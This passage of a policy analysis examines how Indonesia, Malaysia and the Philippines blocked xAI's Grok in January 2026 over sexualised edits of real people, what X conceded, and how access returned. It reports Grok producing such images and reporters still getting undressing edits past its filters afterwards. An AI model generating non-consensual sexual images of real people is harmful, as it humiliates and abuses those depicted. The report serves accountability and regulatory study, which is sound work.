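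The 6.4% figure is also an average of uneven weeks. Productivity fell clearly in the first week, was close to normal in the second and third, and dipped again in the fourth. Tuesday 25 April, in the fourth week, was a public holiday in Italy but not in France, and most of the comparison users were French. The estimate is adjusted for the number of working days, but that would not account for Italians who also took the Monday off.

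A study of financial analysts gives more direct evidence about use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. During the cut-off, Italian analysts' reports showed less sign of AI, and the analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The effect was larger for analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-written, as expected if losing ChatGPT was the cause. So at least some professionals used AI less, even though a VPN would have restored their access.

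These results probably overstate what the Grok blocks could do. OpenAI withdrew all of ChatGPT, while Grok on X kept working. Italians in 2023 also had few other chatbots to switch to, whereas people who lost Grok in 2026 had several chatbots and many undressing apps. And a bank analyst may have to obey a workplace rule against VPNs, which wouldn't apply to someone making sexual images on their own phone.

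Another limitation is that the studies estimate what people lost when a useful tool disappeared, which is not what the three governments wanted to know. A fall in programmers' output is weak evidence about whether people who wanted to humiliate someone would have given up.

### Countries that never had ChatGPT

A restriction that lasts for years gives people more time to find a way around it. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and early versions required both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists in those countries from using ChatGPT. They trained software to recognise words that early ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of scientific papers posted online before journal publication.

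By August 2023 about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the rate was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot was released to the public. The detection software wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT existed, at broadly similar rates in both groups of countries.

Scientists who don't write in English every day have more use for a tool that polishes their prose, so demand may have been higher in the restricted countries to begin with. In an attempt to allow for this, the study compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use where OpenAI had restricted access. But over 80% of the papers from restricted countries came from China, so the result is mostly about Chinese scientists.

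Geographic restriction was ineffective in science, according to the paper. That conclusion is fair for people with a strong professional reason to use the tool, but casual users may have been less persistent. The paper also cites research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions can discourage casual users even when they fail to stop professionals.

### DeepSeek, Clothoff and Turkey's order on Grok

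In January 2025 the Garante issued the same kind of order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, again over personal data. The companies behind it had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. No study comparable to those on ChatGPT seems to have measured how Italians responded. The dispute shows how much the ChatGPT order had depended on OpenAI's willingness to obey.

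Clothoff is closer to the Grok case because its purpose is to undress people in photographs. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company behind it, registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. There seem to be no published figures on whether fewer Italians used Clothoff or similar apps afterwards. A company whose whole business is making such images would have to give up its product to comply, while xAI could restrict this use of Grok and keep its many others.

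Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that acting against one app or model at a time fails because another quickly replaces it. They describe a Reddit forum with over 90,000 subscribers where people swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. After Reddit closed it in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, which became a centre for making and sharing such material. Reddit is a company and not a state, but people could leave a blocked app just as easily.

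Turkey had acted against Grok itself in July 2025, six months before the three blocks. A court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's posts blocked after the chatbot produced insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The rest of Grok remained available. The order covered only existing posts, so it could not stop Grok from producing similar ones. Many Turkish users were using @Grok again that winter.

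### Indonesia's blocks of PayPal, Steam and Yahoo

Indonesia had also blocked large foreign companies before. In July 2022, the ministry cut off PayPal, Steam and Yahoo for failing to register, then let them return within days.

The ministry blocked online payment and gaming services to make the companies register, not to keep Indonesians from using them, so it had no reason to continue once the companies registered. The threat of a block had also worked on companies such as Google and Meta, which registered before the ministry's deadline.

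But the block also put pressure on the government. Indonesians could not reach the money they kept in PayPal, so the ministry temporarily reopened the service to let them withdraw it. Both the company and the minister who orders a block have more to lose when the service matters a great deal to the public.

Indonesia's block of TikTok in July 2018 is a closer precedent for the Grok case. The government blocked the app over pornography and other material it considered harmful to children. It restored access about a week later, after the company promised to remove such content and set up a local moderation team.

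Some organisations resist for longer. The partial block of Wikipedia in 2026, also over registration, lasted about nine weeks. Wikipedia's parent foundation is a charity that sells no advertising, and people in Indonesia could still read the site, so it may have felt less pressure than PayPal.

### Whether short blocks are mainly a way to bargain

The table compares these cases with Grok.

| Case | How the state acted | Type of service | Main concern | What followed |
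|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Order to the company, which withdrew the service | Standalone chatbot | Privacy | Returned after four weeks with new notices and opt-outs |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Order to the companies, which disputed that EU law applied | Standalone chatbot | Privacy | No published measurement of use |
| Clothoff, Italy, 2025 | Order to the company | Undressing app | Sexual abuse and privacy | No published measurement of use |
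| Grok posts, Turkey, 2025 | Court order against particular content | Chatbot account on a social network | Insults to leaders and religion | Turkish users kept using Grok |
| PayPal, Steam and Yahoo, Indonesia, 2022 | Block by internet providers | Payments, games and web services | Failure to register | Returned within days |
| Grok, three countries, 2026 | Block by internet providers | Standalone chatbot, also built into a social network | Sexual abuse | Returned within about three weeks |

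Bargaining best explains the Indonesian blocks of 2022, because the ministry wanted only registration. It also explains much of what happened in Italy after 11 April, when the Garante told OpenAI exactly what it had to do to return. A block of a few days or weeks can't do much about long-term use, since people can go back to the service as soon as the block ends.

Officials would argue that a temporary block also protects people while the company fixes the problem. That argument was reasonable in Italy, where OpenAI stopped serving everyone it could identify as Italian, but weaker for Grok, which stayed available on X.

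Bargaining works best when the government can check a company's promises before restoring access. Indonesian officials could look up whether PayPal had registered, and the Garante could see the new forms on OpenAI's website. A promise that Grok will refuse sexual edits of real people is much harder to check. Officials would need to test many differently worded requests on X and on Grok's website and app, and repeat the tests later because xAI can change its filters at any time.

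## What X and xAI conceded and how access was restored

X and xAI changed Grok twice in January, on the 9th and the 14th. Both changes mainly affected Grok on X, and the company announced both before any of the three governments restored access. Afterwards, it mostly gave those governments assurances, some in writing.

### The paywall of 9 January

On Friday 9 January the @Grok account began telling people who asked for an image that they needed a paid subscription. X had originally offered the feature free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). When a Reuters reporter asked for a picture of himself in a bikini, @Grok replied that the tool was only for paying subscribers.

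The charge probably reduced the number of requests. It also made the remaining users easier to trace, because subscribers have to give X their credit card and personal details, according to Dawn's *Grok to offer image generation only to paid subscribers after backlash*. But a subscriber could still ask @Grok for the same edit of a stranger's photograph, and @Grok would publish it.

The paywall left the other three routes open. TechSpot (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit pictures on X, either through the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

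### The announcement of 14 January

X's safety account announced the second change late on Wednesday 14 January, US time. It was already Thursday in Asia, so some reports date the announcement to the 15th. It had three main parts:

- @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes. This applied to every user, including subscribers.
- Only subscribers could create or edit images through the @Grok account.
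- X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in such clothes wherever those images are illegal.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the bar on edits applied worldwide, while the geoblock depended on the user's location. X also said it would remove posts containing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse.

Reports quote X's geoblock promise differently. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X as saying "We now geoblock", which describes a block already in force. *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (The Star, 2026) quotes X as saying "we will geoblock" and that xAI "is implementing similar geoblocking measures for the Grok app". X may have revised the post, but in either case the app's geoblock was still unfinished.

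The table shows what each step covered.

| Route | 9 January | 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Images for subscribers only | No edits of real people into revealing clothes; geoblock on generating such images where illegal |
| "Edit image" button | No change | Unclear; the geoblock applied to "Grok in X", but the bar on edits mentioned only the Grok account |
| Grok website | No change | No specific promise in the announcement as reported |
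| Grok app | No change | Geoblock in preparation |

It is hardest to tell whether the restrictions covered the "Edit image" button. X said that only subscribers could now edit images "via the Grok account". Free users could still access the button the next day, according to the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) and The Washington Times (2026), although some outlets took X's statement to cover all editing on X.

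Even a perfect geoblock would have let users in countries where such images are legal make them of Indonesians, Malaysians and Filipinos. The national blocks had a similar gap, since they didn't stop users abroad. X also got to decide which countries the geoblock covered. TechSpot reported that X applied it in Britain, citing a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. It is less clear that X would have included the Philippines, where officials had relied partly on child-protection laws that don't cover a picture of an adult in a bikini.

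The announcement also covered less than Malaysia's complaint, because X probably wouldn't have counted removing a Muslim woman's hijab as showing her in revealing clothes.

### The Philippines: a pledge and an unclear assessment

All three governments presented their blocks as conditional. Trajano wrote on 27 January that access would return only once the companies had shown that they complied with local law and had introduced stronger preventive measures. By then, two of the three blocks had already ended on weaker terms.

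The Philippines moved fastest. By Monday 19 January, three days after the block began, DICT had said xAI had resolved the immediate misuse but had given no details of the fixes (Rilloraza, 2026, *DICT acknowledges xAI’s fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines*). DICT, NTC and CICC still had to meet xAI and review its safeguards.

CICC announced on Wednesday 21 January that it would lift the block. It said xAI had promised that its platform "will no longer use any content manipulation" (Lema, 2026, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*). Taken literally, this was a far larger concession than the one of 14 January, because Grok would have had to stop editing photographs altogether.

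Other reports describe a smaller promise. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that xAI pledged to disable the features people could use to make deepfakes and to exclude pornography. BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI* (2026) describes these modifications as "for the Philippine market", which suggests a local version of Grok. All of these accounts rely on CICC's description of the pledge, with no statement from xAI to compare it with.

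When DICT confirmed on Friday 23 January that the block had been lifted, it described even more modest changes. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) mentions tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of acceptable-use rules. Daily Tribune's *DICT eyes lifting Grok ban with protections* (2026) reports that Aguda had told reporters two days earlier that high-risk features were now only for premium accounts. But X had introduced its paywall a week before the Philippine block. It seems doubtful that Filipinos ever received a separate version of Grok, and most of what officials described resembles the changes X had already announced for everyone.

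It is also unclear what the government tested. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Paraiso, who had said a few days earlier that the government couldn't base decisions on announcements. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that DICT lifted the block after a technical assessment led by CICC and NTC. But the Daily Tribune's report of 23 January places the assessment before the block, which would mean the agencies assessed the original problem and not xAI's fixes.

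The Newsbytes.PH version fits Paraiso's remark better, but it also says DICT concluded that xAI had dealt with the immediate misuse "based on information provided by xAI". Officials didn't say which prompts they had tried, how many, or whether they had tested Grok on X as well as the website and app. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, dates the investigation from 16 to 21 January. DICT had declared the misuse resolved on the fourth day. Officials may have run a real test, but the public evidence mainly shows the agencies accepting the company's account.

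### Malaysia: a meeting, then documents

On 15 January Fahmi said Malaysia would lift its block only when X had comprehensively demonstrated that Grok could no longer produce images or videos that people could misuse, according to Bernama's *Temporary Block On Grok To Be Lifted Only After Safety Fix* (2026). He said X had disabled several prompts, but MCMC considered this insufficient. He spoke hours after X's announcement, and it is unclear whether he had taken it into account. The next day MCMC gave the platforms further guidance, requiring comprehensive content moderation and security mechanisms, The Vibes reported.

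X's Asia-Pacific representatives then met Fahmi, his deputy and senior MCMC officials for an hour in Putrajaya, Malaysia's administrative capital, on 21 January. They told him that people could no longer use Grok to make or edit pornographic or other sexual material. Free Malaysia Today's headline *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* (2026) attributes this claim to the minister, but at that stage he was relying only on what the company had told him.

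Fahmi told reporters that takedown requests for content on X stood at about 50%, which he called moderate. He apparently meant that X had acted on about half of them.

Fahmi told parliament on 22 January that X would have to confirm its measures formally so that MCMC could assess how well they worked, according to Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026). X sent documents and letters, and on 23 January Fahmi announced that MCMC had reviewed them and confirmed that several safety measures were "functioning as intended", in the words of The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse, says Fahmi* (2026). Malay Mail also reports that MCMC verified the measures after reviewing X's documentation.

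A document can explain what a filter is supposed to refuse, but it can't show what happens when a user rephrases the request, and neither report describes MCMC trying this. Fahmi said the problems people had complained about were no longer occurring, which might mean that MCMC's staff had repeated some of the requests, or that new complaints had stopped arriving. A lack of new complaints would be weak evidence that the problems had stopped, because MCMC had recorded only 17 complaints in total, eight of them tags on social media, and standalone Grok was still blocked.

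MCMC was more cautious than its minister. It said on 23 January that it had lifted the restriction, subject to monitoring, after considering X's explanations and "initial assurances". The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) notes that MCMC did not specify the measures. Eight days after Fahmi demanded a comprehensive demonstration, Malaysia settled for documents from the company. This was still better than what the Philippines is known to have obtained, because MCMC could later compare Grok's behaviour with specific written claims.

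The negotiations also exposed a weakness in Malaysia's new Online Safety Act, which Fahmi said did not apply to X because the company had reported fewer than eight million users in Malaysia. He promised to review the threshold, arguing that harm can begin on a small platform and spread to others. In the meantime, MCMC could restrict Grok again under the 1998 Act if the problems recurred.

### Indonesia: access first, testing later

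Indonesia kept its block in place the longest. On 26 January, Hafid told a parliamentary commission that the block was still in force while the ministry waited for "certainty of compliance", according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). By then, Grok had returned in Malaysia and the Philippines.

Five days later, on Saturday 31 January, Alexander Sabar said Komdigi would restore access on conditions, after X Corp had sent Hafid a written commitment, as reported by Carmona (2026), in *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*. Access returned on 1 February. The letter listed four kinds of measures:

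- stronger technical protections;
- limits on certain features;
- changes to internal policies and enforcement;
- procedures for responding to incidents.

These four changes are so general that a company could make all of them and still let Grok produce bikini edits of strangers. In its public account, Komdigi didn't name a type of image that Grok would now refuse or say whether the measures covered standalone Grok.

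Reports also differ on whether X had carried out the measures. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes Sabar as saying that X had outlined "concrete plans". *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026), from the state radio broadcaster RRI, reports that X said it had implemented the measures.

Sabar called the commitment a basis for evaluation and not the end of supervision, and said the ministry would keep verifying and testing the steps X claimed to have taken. Komdigi therefore restored access first and planned to test them afterwards. Regulation 5 requires proof from a company that wants its service restored, and a list of intentions does not adequately replace it.

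The ministry kept the power to block Grok again if it found violations. But enforcement depends on officials looking for violations, and Sabar announced neither a timetable for the tests nor a standard Grok would have to meet.

### Whether the blocks caused the changes

The order of events rules out some explanations. The table sets the company's steps beside what governments had done by then.

| Date in January | Governments | X and xAI |
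|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | India, Malaysia and Britain demand action or explanations; Indonesia threatens a block; the EU orders X to keep Grok documents | X replies to Malaysia's first notice |
| 9 | Starmer says he has asked for "all options" | Paywall on @Grok; X replies to Ofcom and again to MCMC |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | X makes concessions to India |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
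| 13 | | X meets officials in Jakarta |
| 14 | California announces an investigation | Bar on edits and promise of geoblocks |
| 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok | |

The paywall came before all three blocks. Komdigi's threat of 7 January may have contributed to it, but X also faced demands in several larger markets that week.

The changes of 14 January are harder to explain. They came four days after Indonesia's block and three days after Malaysia's, so those two could have influenced them, but the Philippine block came too late to have done so. Newswav's *PM calls on X to comply with UK laws immediately* (2026) lists both the Ofcom investigation and the first two blocks among the pressures on X. This fits the timing but doesn't show how much each contributed.

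The evidence for British and European pressure is better. Starmer told parliament on 14 January that he had learned that morning that X was acting to comply fully with British law. Kapoor reports that the European Commission also said, before X's public statement, that it had noted "additional measures" X was taking. X had therefore told at least one of these governments, and probably both, about its plans before it told the public. X also confirmed that it was applying the geoblock in Britain.

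This timing makes California an unlikely cause. When Starmer heard from X, it was still night in California and the state's attorney general had not yet announced his investigation, though he may have contacted the company privately beforehand.

The content of the changes supports the same conclusion. If X and xAI had mainly wanted to get the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks lifted, they would have had good reason to start with standalone Grok. Instead, the firmest change applied to the @Grok account on X, the service that Ofcom was investigating and that British politicians were talking about banning. For the standalone app, there was only a promise to add geoblocks later.

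A weakness in this argument is that Indonesian and Malaysian officials were also angry about the pictures on X. The company met officials in Jakarta on 13 January, a day before the announcement, and may have hoped that cleaning up @Grok would satisfy them. The two countries' blocks on Grok could also have worked indirectly, by making a British ban seem less far-fetched, even though neither country had blocked X itself.

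India had already won concessions from X without blocking Grok, including a promise not to allow obscene imagery, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. X would probably have restricted @Grok in mid-January, or perhaps a little later, even if Indonesia and Malaysia had done nothing. The documents that the EU ordered X to keep may eventually make it possible to judge this better.

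The case that the blocks led to the later concessions is much stronger. X sent its letter to Hafid after Indonesia's block, and its representatives travelled to Putrajaya while Malaysia's was in force. xAI approached CICC within days of losing access in the Philippines. Foreign technology companies don't always give medium-sized markets that much attention, and Fahmi praised X's willingness to attend.

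But these meetings don't seem to have produced many new safeguards. Apart from the disputed Philippine pledge, the measures that officials described between 19 January and 1 February either closely resemble the worldwide changes of 9 and 14 January or are too vague to compare with them. On the public record, the three governments mainly obtained local promises to do what X had already announced, though the letters may contain more.

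Governments that relied on investigations were harder to satisfy. Ofcom and the European Commission were still investigating X when Indonesia restored access. Canada's privacy commissioner began two complaints against X and xAI on 15 January, the day after the announcement, according to the commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), and published findings in June.

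## Malaysia's legal action against X and xAI

Two days after blocking Grok, Malaysia announced that it would take X and xAI to court. A court can award damages or order a company to change its product, which a block cannot do. MCMC said it had hired lawyers, but there is no public sign that it filed a case.

### The announcement of 13 January

In a speech in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, Fahmi said MCMC was "considering suing or taking X to court" and had already sued the messaging service Telegram, Malay Mail reported. Later that day, MCMC announced that it had appointed solicitors and would soon begin proceedings against X Corp and xAI, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos*.

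MCMC argued that the companies could be liable even though users had written the requests, because the companies "retain control over Grok's design, deployment, moderation mechanisms, and risk-mitigation measures". It said liability "cannot be disclaimed where systemic safeguards have failed". It added that the companies had not enforced their own policies, and that this may have helped people break Malaysian law (Scoop, *MCMC appoints lawyers, to initiate legal proceedings against Elon Musk’s X*, 2026).

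The statement did not specify which law MCMC would sue under or what it would ask a court to do. According to The Sun Malaysia, Fahmi said Grok had breached both the 1998 Act and the new Online Safety Act. But within ten days he said the new Act did not apply to X.

MCMC also said the companies had taken "no remedial action" after its notices of 3 and 8 January, which was an overstatement. X had replied to both notices and had put @Grok's images behind a paywall on 9 January. MCMC described the notices as orders to remove content, though two days earlier it had called them demands for better safeguards. In court, it would have had to show exactly what the notices required and what X had failed to do.

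### The defence that users made the images

Elon Musk had already given the company's likely answer. In early January he wrote on X that people who made illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it, according to a news report on LexisNexis. He was replying to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what someone writes with it.

A pen is a poor comparison for Grok because Grok can refuse requests. The @Grok account began refusing most requests for bikini edits after 14 January. The user supplies a few words and often someone else's photograph, but Grok makes the new picture and, on X, publishes it from a company-run account. MCMC conceded more than it needed to when it described the content as "generated by users".

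The user is also responsible, since someone who asks for a sexual image of a classmate knows what they are doing, but a court could hold both the user and the company liable. A better defence for the company would be that no filter catches everything and that it shouldn't have to pay for every mistake. MCMC's use of the word "systemic" addresses this argument. To succeed, MCMC would have had to prove that Grok routinely made such images. Researchers' counts from early January would have made that fairly easy.

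Harm would have been harder to prove in Malaysia. Only six of MCMC's 17 complaints were formal submissions to the regulator, according to The Star's *17 complaints against Grok spur meeting with X* (2026). MCMC was not itself a victim of the deepfakes, so it would probably have had to sue over a breach of legal duty or over its own costs, and so few complaints can't have cost much to handle.

A woman whose picture Grok had edited would have a more direct claim. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in London in June 2026 for breaching data protection law and misusing her private information. In July she asked for an order to stop Grok from generating non-consensual sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

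Other governments did go to court with arguments close to MCMC's. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November over inadequate safeguards, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026). Mexico later sued over child sexual abuse material, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). Plaintiffs in a California class action make a similar claim about safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). They filed it on 23 January, the day Malaysia restored access to Grok.

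xAI, meanwhile, has tried to make a user answer for such images. In July it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether xAI is liable for what its users request, so MCMC's theory is untested.

### Collecting from companies abroad

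Even if MCMC had won, it might have struggled to collect any money. X Corp and xAI are American companies, and they could have argued that a Malaysian court had no authority over them. White & Case, an international law firm, made that argument when 1MDB, Malaysia's scandal-hit state investment fund, served a lawsuit on the firm's British offices. The High Court rejected the argument, and the firm appealed, Bernama reported. To reach assets in the United States, MCMC would probably also have had to ask an American court to recognise the judgment, which would have given X and xAI another chance to object.

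MCMC has gone to a foreign court at least once. It brought a defamation case in Thailand against a writer living there, which worried free speech advocates, and withdrew it in February 2026 after mediation, according to Star Tribune's *A writer is cleared by Thai court* (2026).

MCMC could have threatened to block Grok again if the companies ignored a judgment, but it already had the power to block Grok without suing.

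### No sign of a filing

Soon after the announcement, Fahmi said MCMC was trying to arrange a meeting with X for the following week, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MCMC seeks meeting with X as it prepares legal action over Grok* (2026). When they met on 21 January, Free Malaysia Today described legal action as something MCMC had been considering earlier.

Access returned two days later, and The Star's account of Fahmi's press conference that day doesn't mention a lawsuit. In its own statement, MCMC promised strict action against future violations, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026).

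There seems to be no later report of a filing, a settlement or a formal decision to drop the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action against X* (2026) says MCMC "initiated legal action", but its timeline ends on 23 January without recording a filing.

A remark by Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, also suggests that MCMC never sued over Grok. In November she told reporters that MCMC was suing Google for the first time and had previously taken legal action against Telegram, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC’s suit against Google over harmful YouTube content served on lawyers* (2026). She wasn't giving a complete list, but a case against X would have been a more recent example. MCMC could have sued without announcing it, although it publicised its other cases. The public evidence therefore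 suggests that MCMC only threatened to sue.

MCMC had made a similar threat on 23 June 2023, when it announced legal action against Meta, which owns Facebook, over scams, gambling and posts about race, religion and royalty. As with X, it did not say what the action would be, according to JURIST's *Malaysia to take legal actions against Meta* (2023). By 4 July Meta had agreed to cooperate with MCMC and the police. *Proposed Legal Action Against Meta*, a briefing by the law firm LHAG, concluded that the action had "proven to be effective", though an agreement to cooperate doesn't show that Meta removed more posts.

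Both companies came to a meeting within about two weeks of the announcement, so MCMC may announce legal action partly to get a company to negotiate. Malaysia was also blocking Grok at the time, so it is impossible to tell how much the threat influenced X.

### The suit against Telegram

MCMC did sue Telegram, bringing a civil case on 21 May 2025 against the platform and the unidentified administrators of two channels, Edisi Siasat and Edisi Khas, which presented themselves as whistleblowers. MCMC alleged that the channels were spreading material that could erode trust in public institutions and threaten social order.

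MCMC called the Telegram case its first against a licensed social media platform, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MCMC wins injunction to halt 33 harmful articles on Telegram channels*. It accused Telegram of breaching Section 263 of the 1998 Act by failing to remove the channels after official orders. MCMC later used the same section to make internet providers block Grok.

The court moved slowly and at first granted only part of MCMC's request. In September 2025, Judge Mahazan Mat Taib barred the defendants from republishing specified content. She refused at that stage to make Telegram close the channels or reveal who ran them, according to my-caselaw's summary of *Suruhanjaya Komunikasi Dan Multimedia Malaysia (MCMC), Cyberjaya v INDIVIDU YANG TIDAK DIKENALI*.

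MCMC appealed, and in October the judge granted a temporary order while the appeal was pending. The order covered 33 articles and required the defendants to shut down the channels. She criticised Telegram for complying technically with her September order while ignoring its purpose.

On 14 November MCMC won a default judgment against the two channels because they never responded. It had notified their administrators of the suit through newspaper advertisements, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC secures default judgment against ‘whistleblower’ channels on Telegram* (2025). The court had yet to decide on damages or on MCMC's application for a default judgment against Telegram itself, according to The Star's *MCMC obtains default judgment against administrators of two Telegram channels* (2025).

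This makes the case a weak precedent for suing xAI. A default judgment doesn't show whether an argument would succeed against a defendant who contests it, and MCMC will struggle to collect damages if it can't find the people who owe them.

### The suits against Google

On 25 November 2026, MCMC announced two suits against Google over YouTube videos, seeking RM600 million (about US$145 million) in total. It wants RM300 million in each case, split equally between general, aggravated and exemplary damages, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC sues Google for RM600m over ‘systemic failure’ to curb harmful content* (2026). Exemplary damages are meant to punish and deter.

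The first suit concerns gambling, scams and fraud, and accuses Google of negligence and breaching its statutory duties and licence conditions. MCMC sent YouTube 74,703 reports between 1 January and 28 October, nearly all about online gambling. MCMC says 4,950 of the reports received no response, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026).

Press reports disagree about how many gambling reports YouTube responded to within a day. Xinhua gives 32,781, or about 44%, while Malaysiakini gives 2,781, or about 4%. Malaysiakini also ends the period on 8 October instead of 28 October, so it may have dropped the first digit from both numbers. If Xinhua is right, Google can argue that it handled a large share of the reports promptly.

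The damages partly reflect the staff time MCMC spent on more than 50,000 harmful items, so the regulator can claim for a loss of its own. It would have struggled to show such a loss with 17 complaints about Grok. But its argument about control is weaker against Google, because YouTube mostly hosts videos that other people make.

The second suit concerns material closer to political speech. The republished videos feature the blogger Wan Muhammad Azri Wan Deris, known as Papagomo, and Malaysiakini reports that the disputed content includes statements against government leaders. MCMC says an injunction of 19 June already covered the material. The Star's *Court restrains Papagomo from publishing defamatory statements against MCMC* (2026) reports that the court granted an injunction on 24 June without hearing the blogger's side. It is unclear whether these are the same order, but MCMC had at least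 one dispute of its own with the blogger before it sued Google over his videos.

### When Malaysia blocks and when it sues

The table compares the three cases.

| Company | Licensed in Malaysia? | What MCMC did | Speed | Known result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Yes | Sued in May 2025 | Five months to an order closing two channels | Orders covering 33 articles; claim against Telegram undecided in mid-November 2025 |
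| X and xAI | No | Blocked Grok and threatened to sue in January 2026 | Eight days from first notice to block | Twelve days without standalone Grok in Malaysia |
| Google | Yes | Sued in November 2026 | Suit followed about ten months of reports | RM600 million claim, undecided |

Licensing is probably the main legal difference. Telegram obtained a licence in January 2025, and YouTube has counted as licensed since 1 January 2026, according to The Star's *Major social media, messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026). MCMC could therefore accuse both of breaking licence duties. X had no licence because it had reported fewer than eight million Malaysian users.

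A lower threshold would probably bring X into the system, as Rahmat Lim & Partners noted in January, and make X easier to sue, but it might not cover standalone Grok. Bernama reported that Fahmi called the case "hybrid" because X is a social network and Grok is an AI application.

MCMC also had practical reasons to treat Google differently, since Grok was easier to block and harder to sue. Blocking YouTube would have affected millions of people, and Google is a major investor in Malaysia, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia regulator seeks $188m damages from Google over 'harmful' content* (2026) points out. Google also has lawyers there who could accept the court papers. No official has given these reasons for the choice, and three cases are too few to establish a policy.

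The type of harm also matters. MCMC could spend months recording how YouTube handled gambling videos before asking for compensation, but a judgment after five months would have done little about a tool that was producing new images every hour.

None of these actions has cost a company much so far. X kept its social network open in Malaysia throughout the block, so it probably lost little revenue. The claim against Google is large by comparison, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in more than that in a day. A ruling that Google had breached its licence could matter more than the money if it made later suits easier.

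A lawsuit takes longer partly because a judge can refuse what the regulator wants, as Judge Mahazan did at first in the Telegram case. Because MCMC blocked Grok without a lawsuit, no judge reviewed the block, and no court could order compensation for Malaysian victims or make xAI disclose what people in Malaysia had asked Grok to produce.

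## Whether the safeguards held after access returned

All three governments restored access based on promises, so what they gained depends on what Grok produced afterwards. The @Grok account on X produced far fewer sexual images of real people than it had around the New Year, but it still produced some. Reporters who used Grok in private in late January still got sexual images from most of their requests.

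### Tests in the days after 14 January

@Grok's output had already changed before X announced its new restrictions late on 14 January. AI Forensics examined images from 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, down from about half in its sample from the turn of the year. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 8 January it had stopped @Grok from fulfilling requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, which would explain the drop. It said it had extended the same measures to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

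If that date is right, xAI made its most effective change two days before Indonesia's block, so none of the three blocks can have caused it. Komdigi's threat of 7 January may still have contributed, along with pressure from Britain, India and the EU. But only xAI has given that date, and the AI Forensics samples can't show which day in early January the images changed.

xAI's claim about the rest of Grok is harder to believe, because journalists tested it almost immediately. Using free accounts on the Grok website in Britain and the United States, reporters removed the clothing from two images of men, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. The app in Britain asked a reporter for a year of birth and then produced the image. Bouchaud, the AI Forensics researcher, uploaded a picture of someone who appeared to be a woman, asked for a bikini and got one. Journalists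 at The Verge and the investigative outlet Bellingcat also made sexualised images from Britain.

Standalone Grok had some moderation and refused several of Bouchaud's requests. WIRED found that some users of a pornography forum could still make nude images and videos, while others complained that nothing worked any more. Either xAI was changing the filters from hour to hour or they were inconsistent, so a handful of successful attempts can't show how often the safeguards failed.

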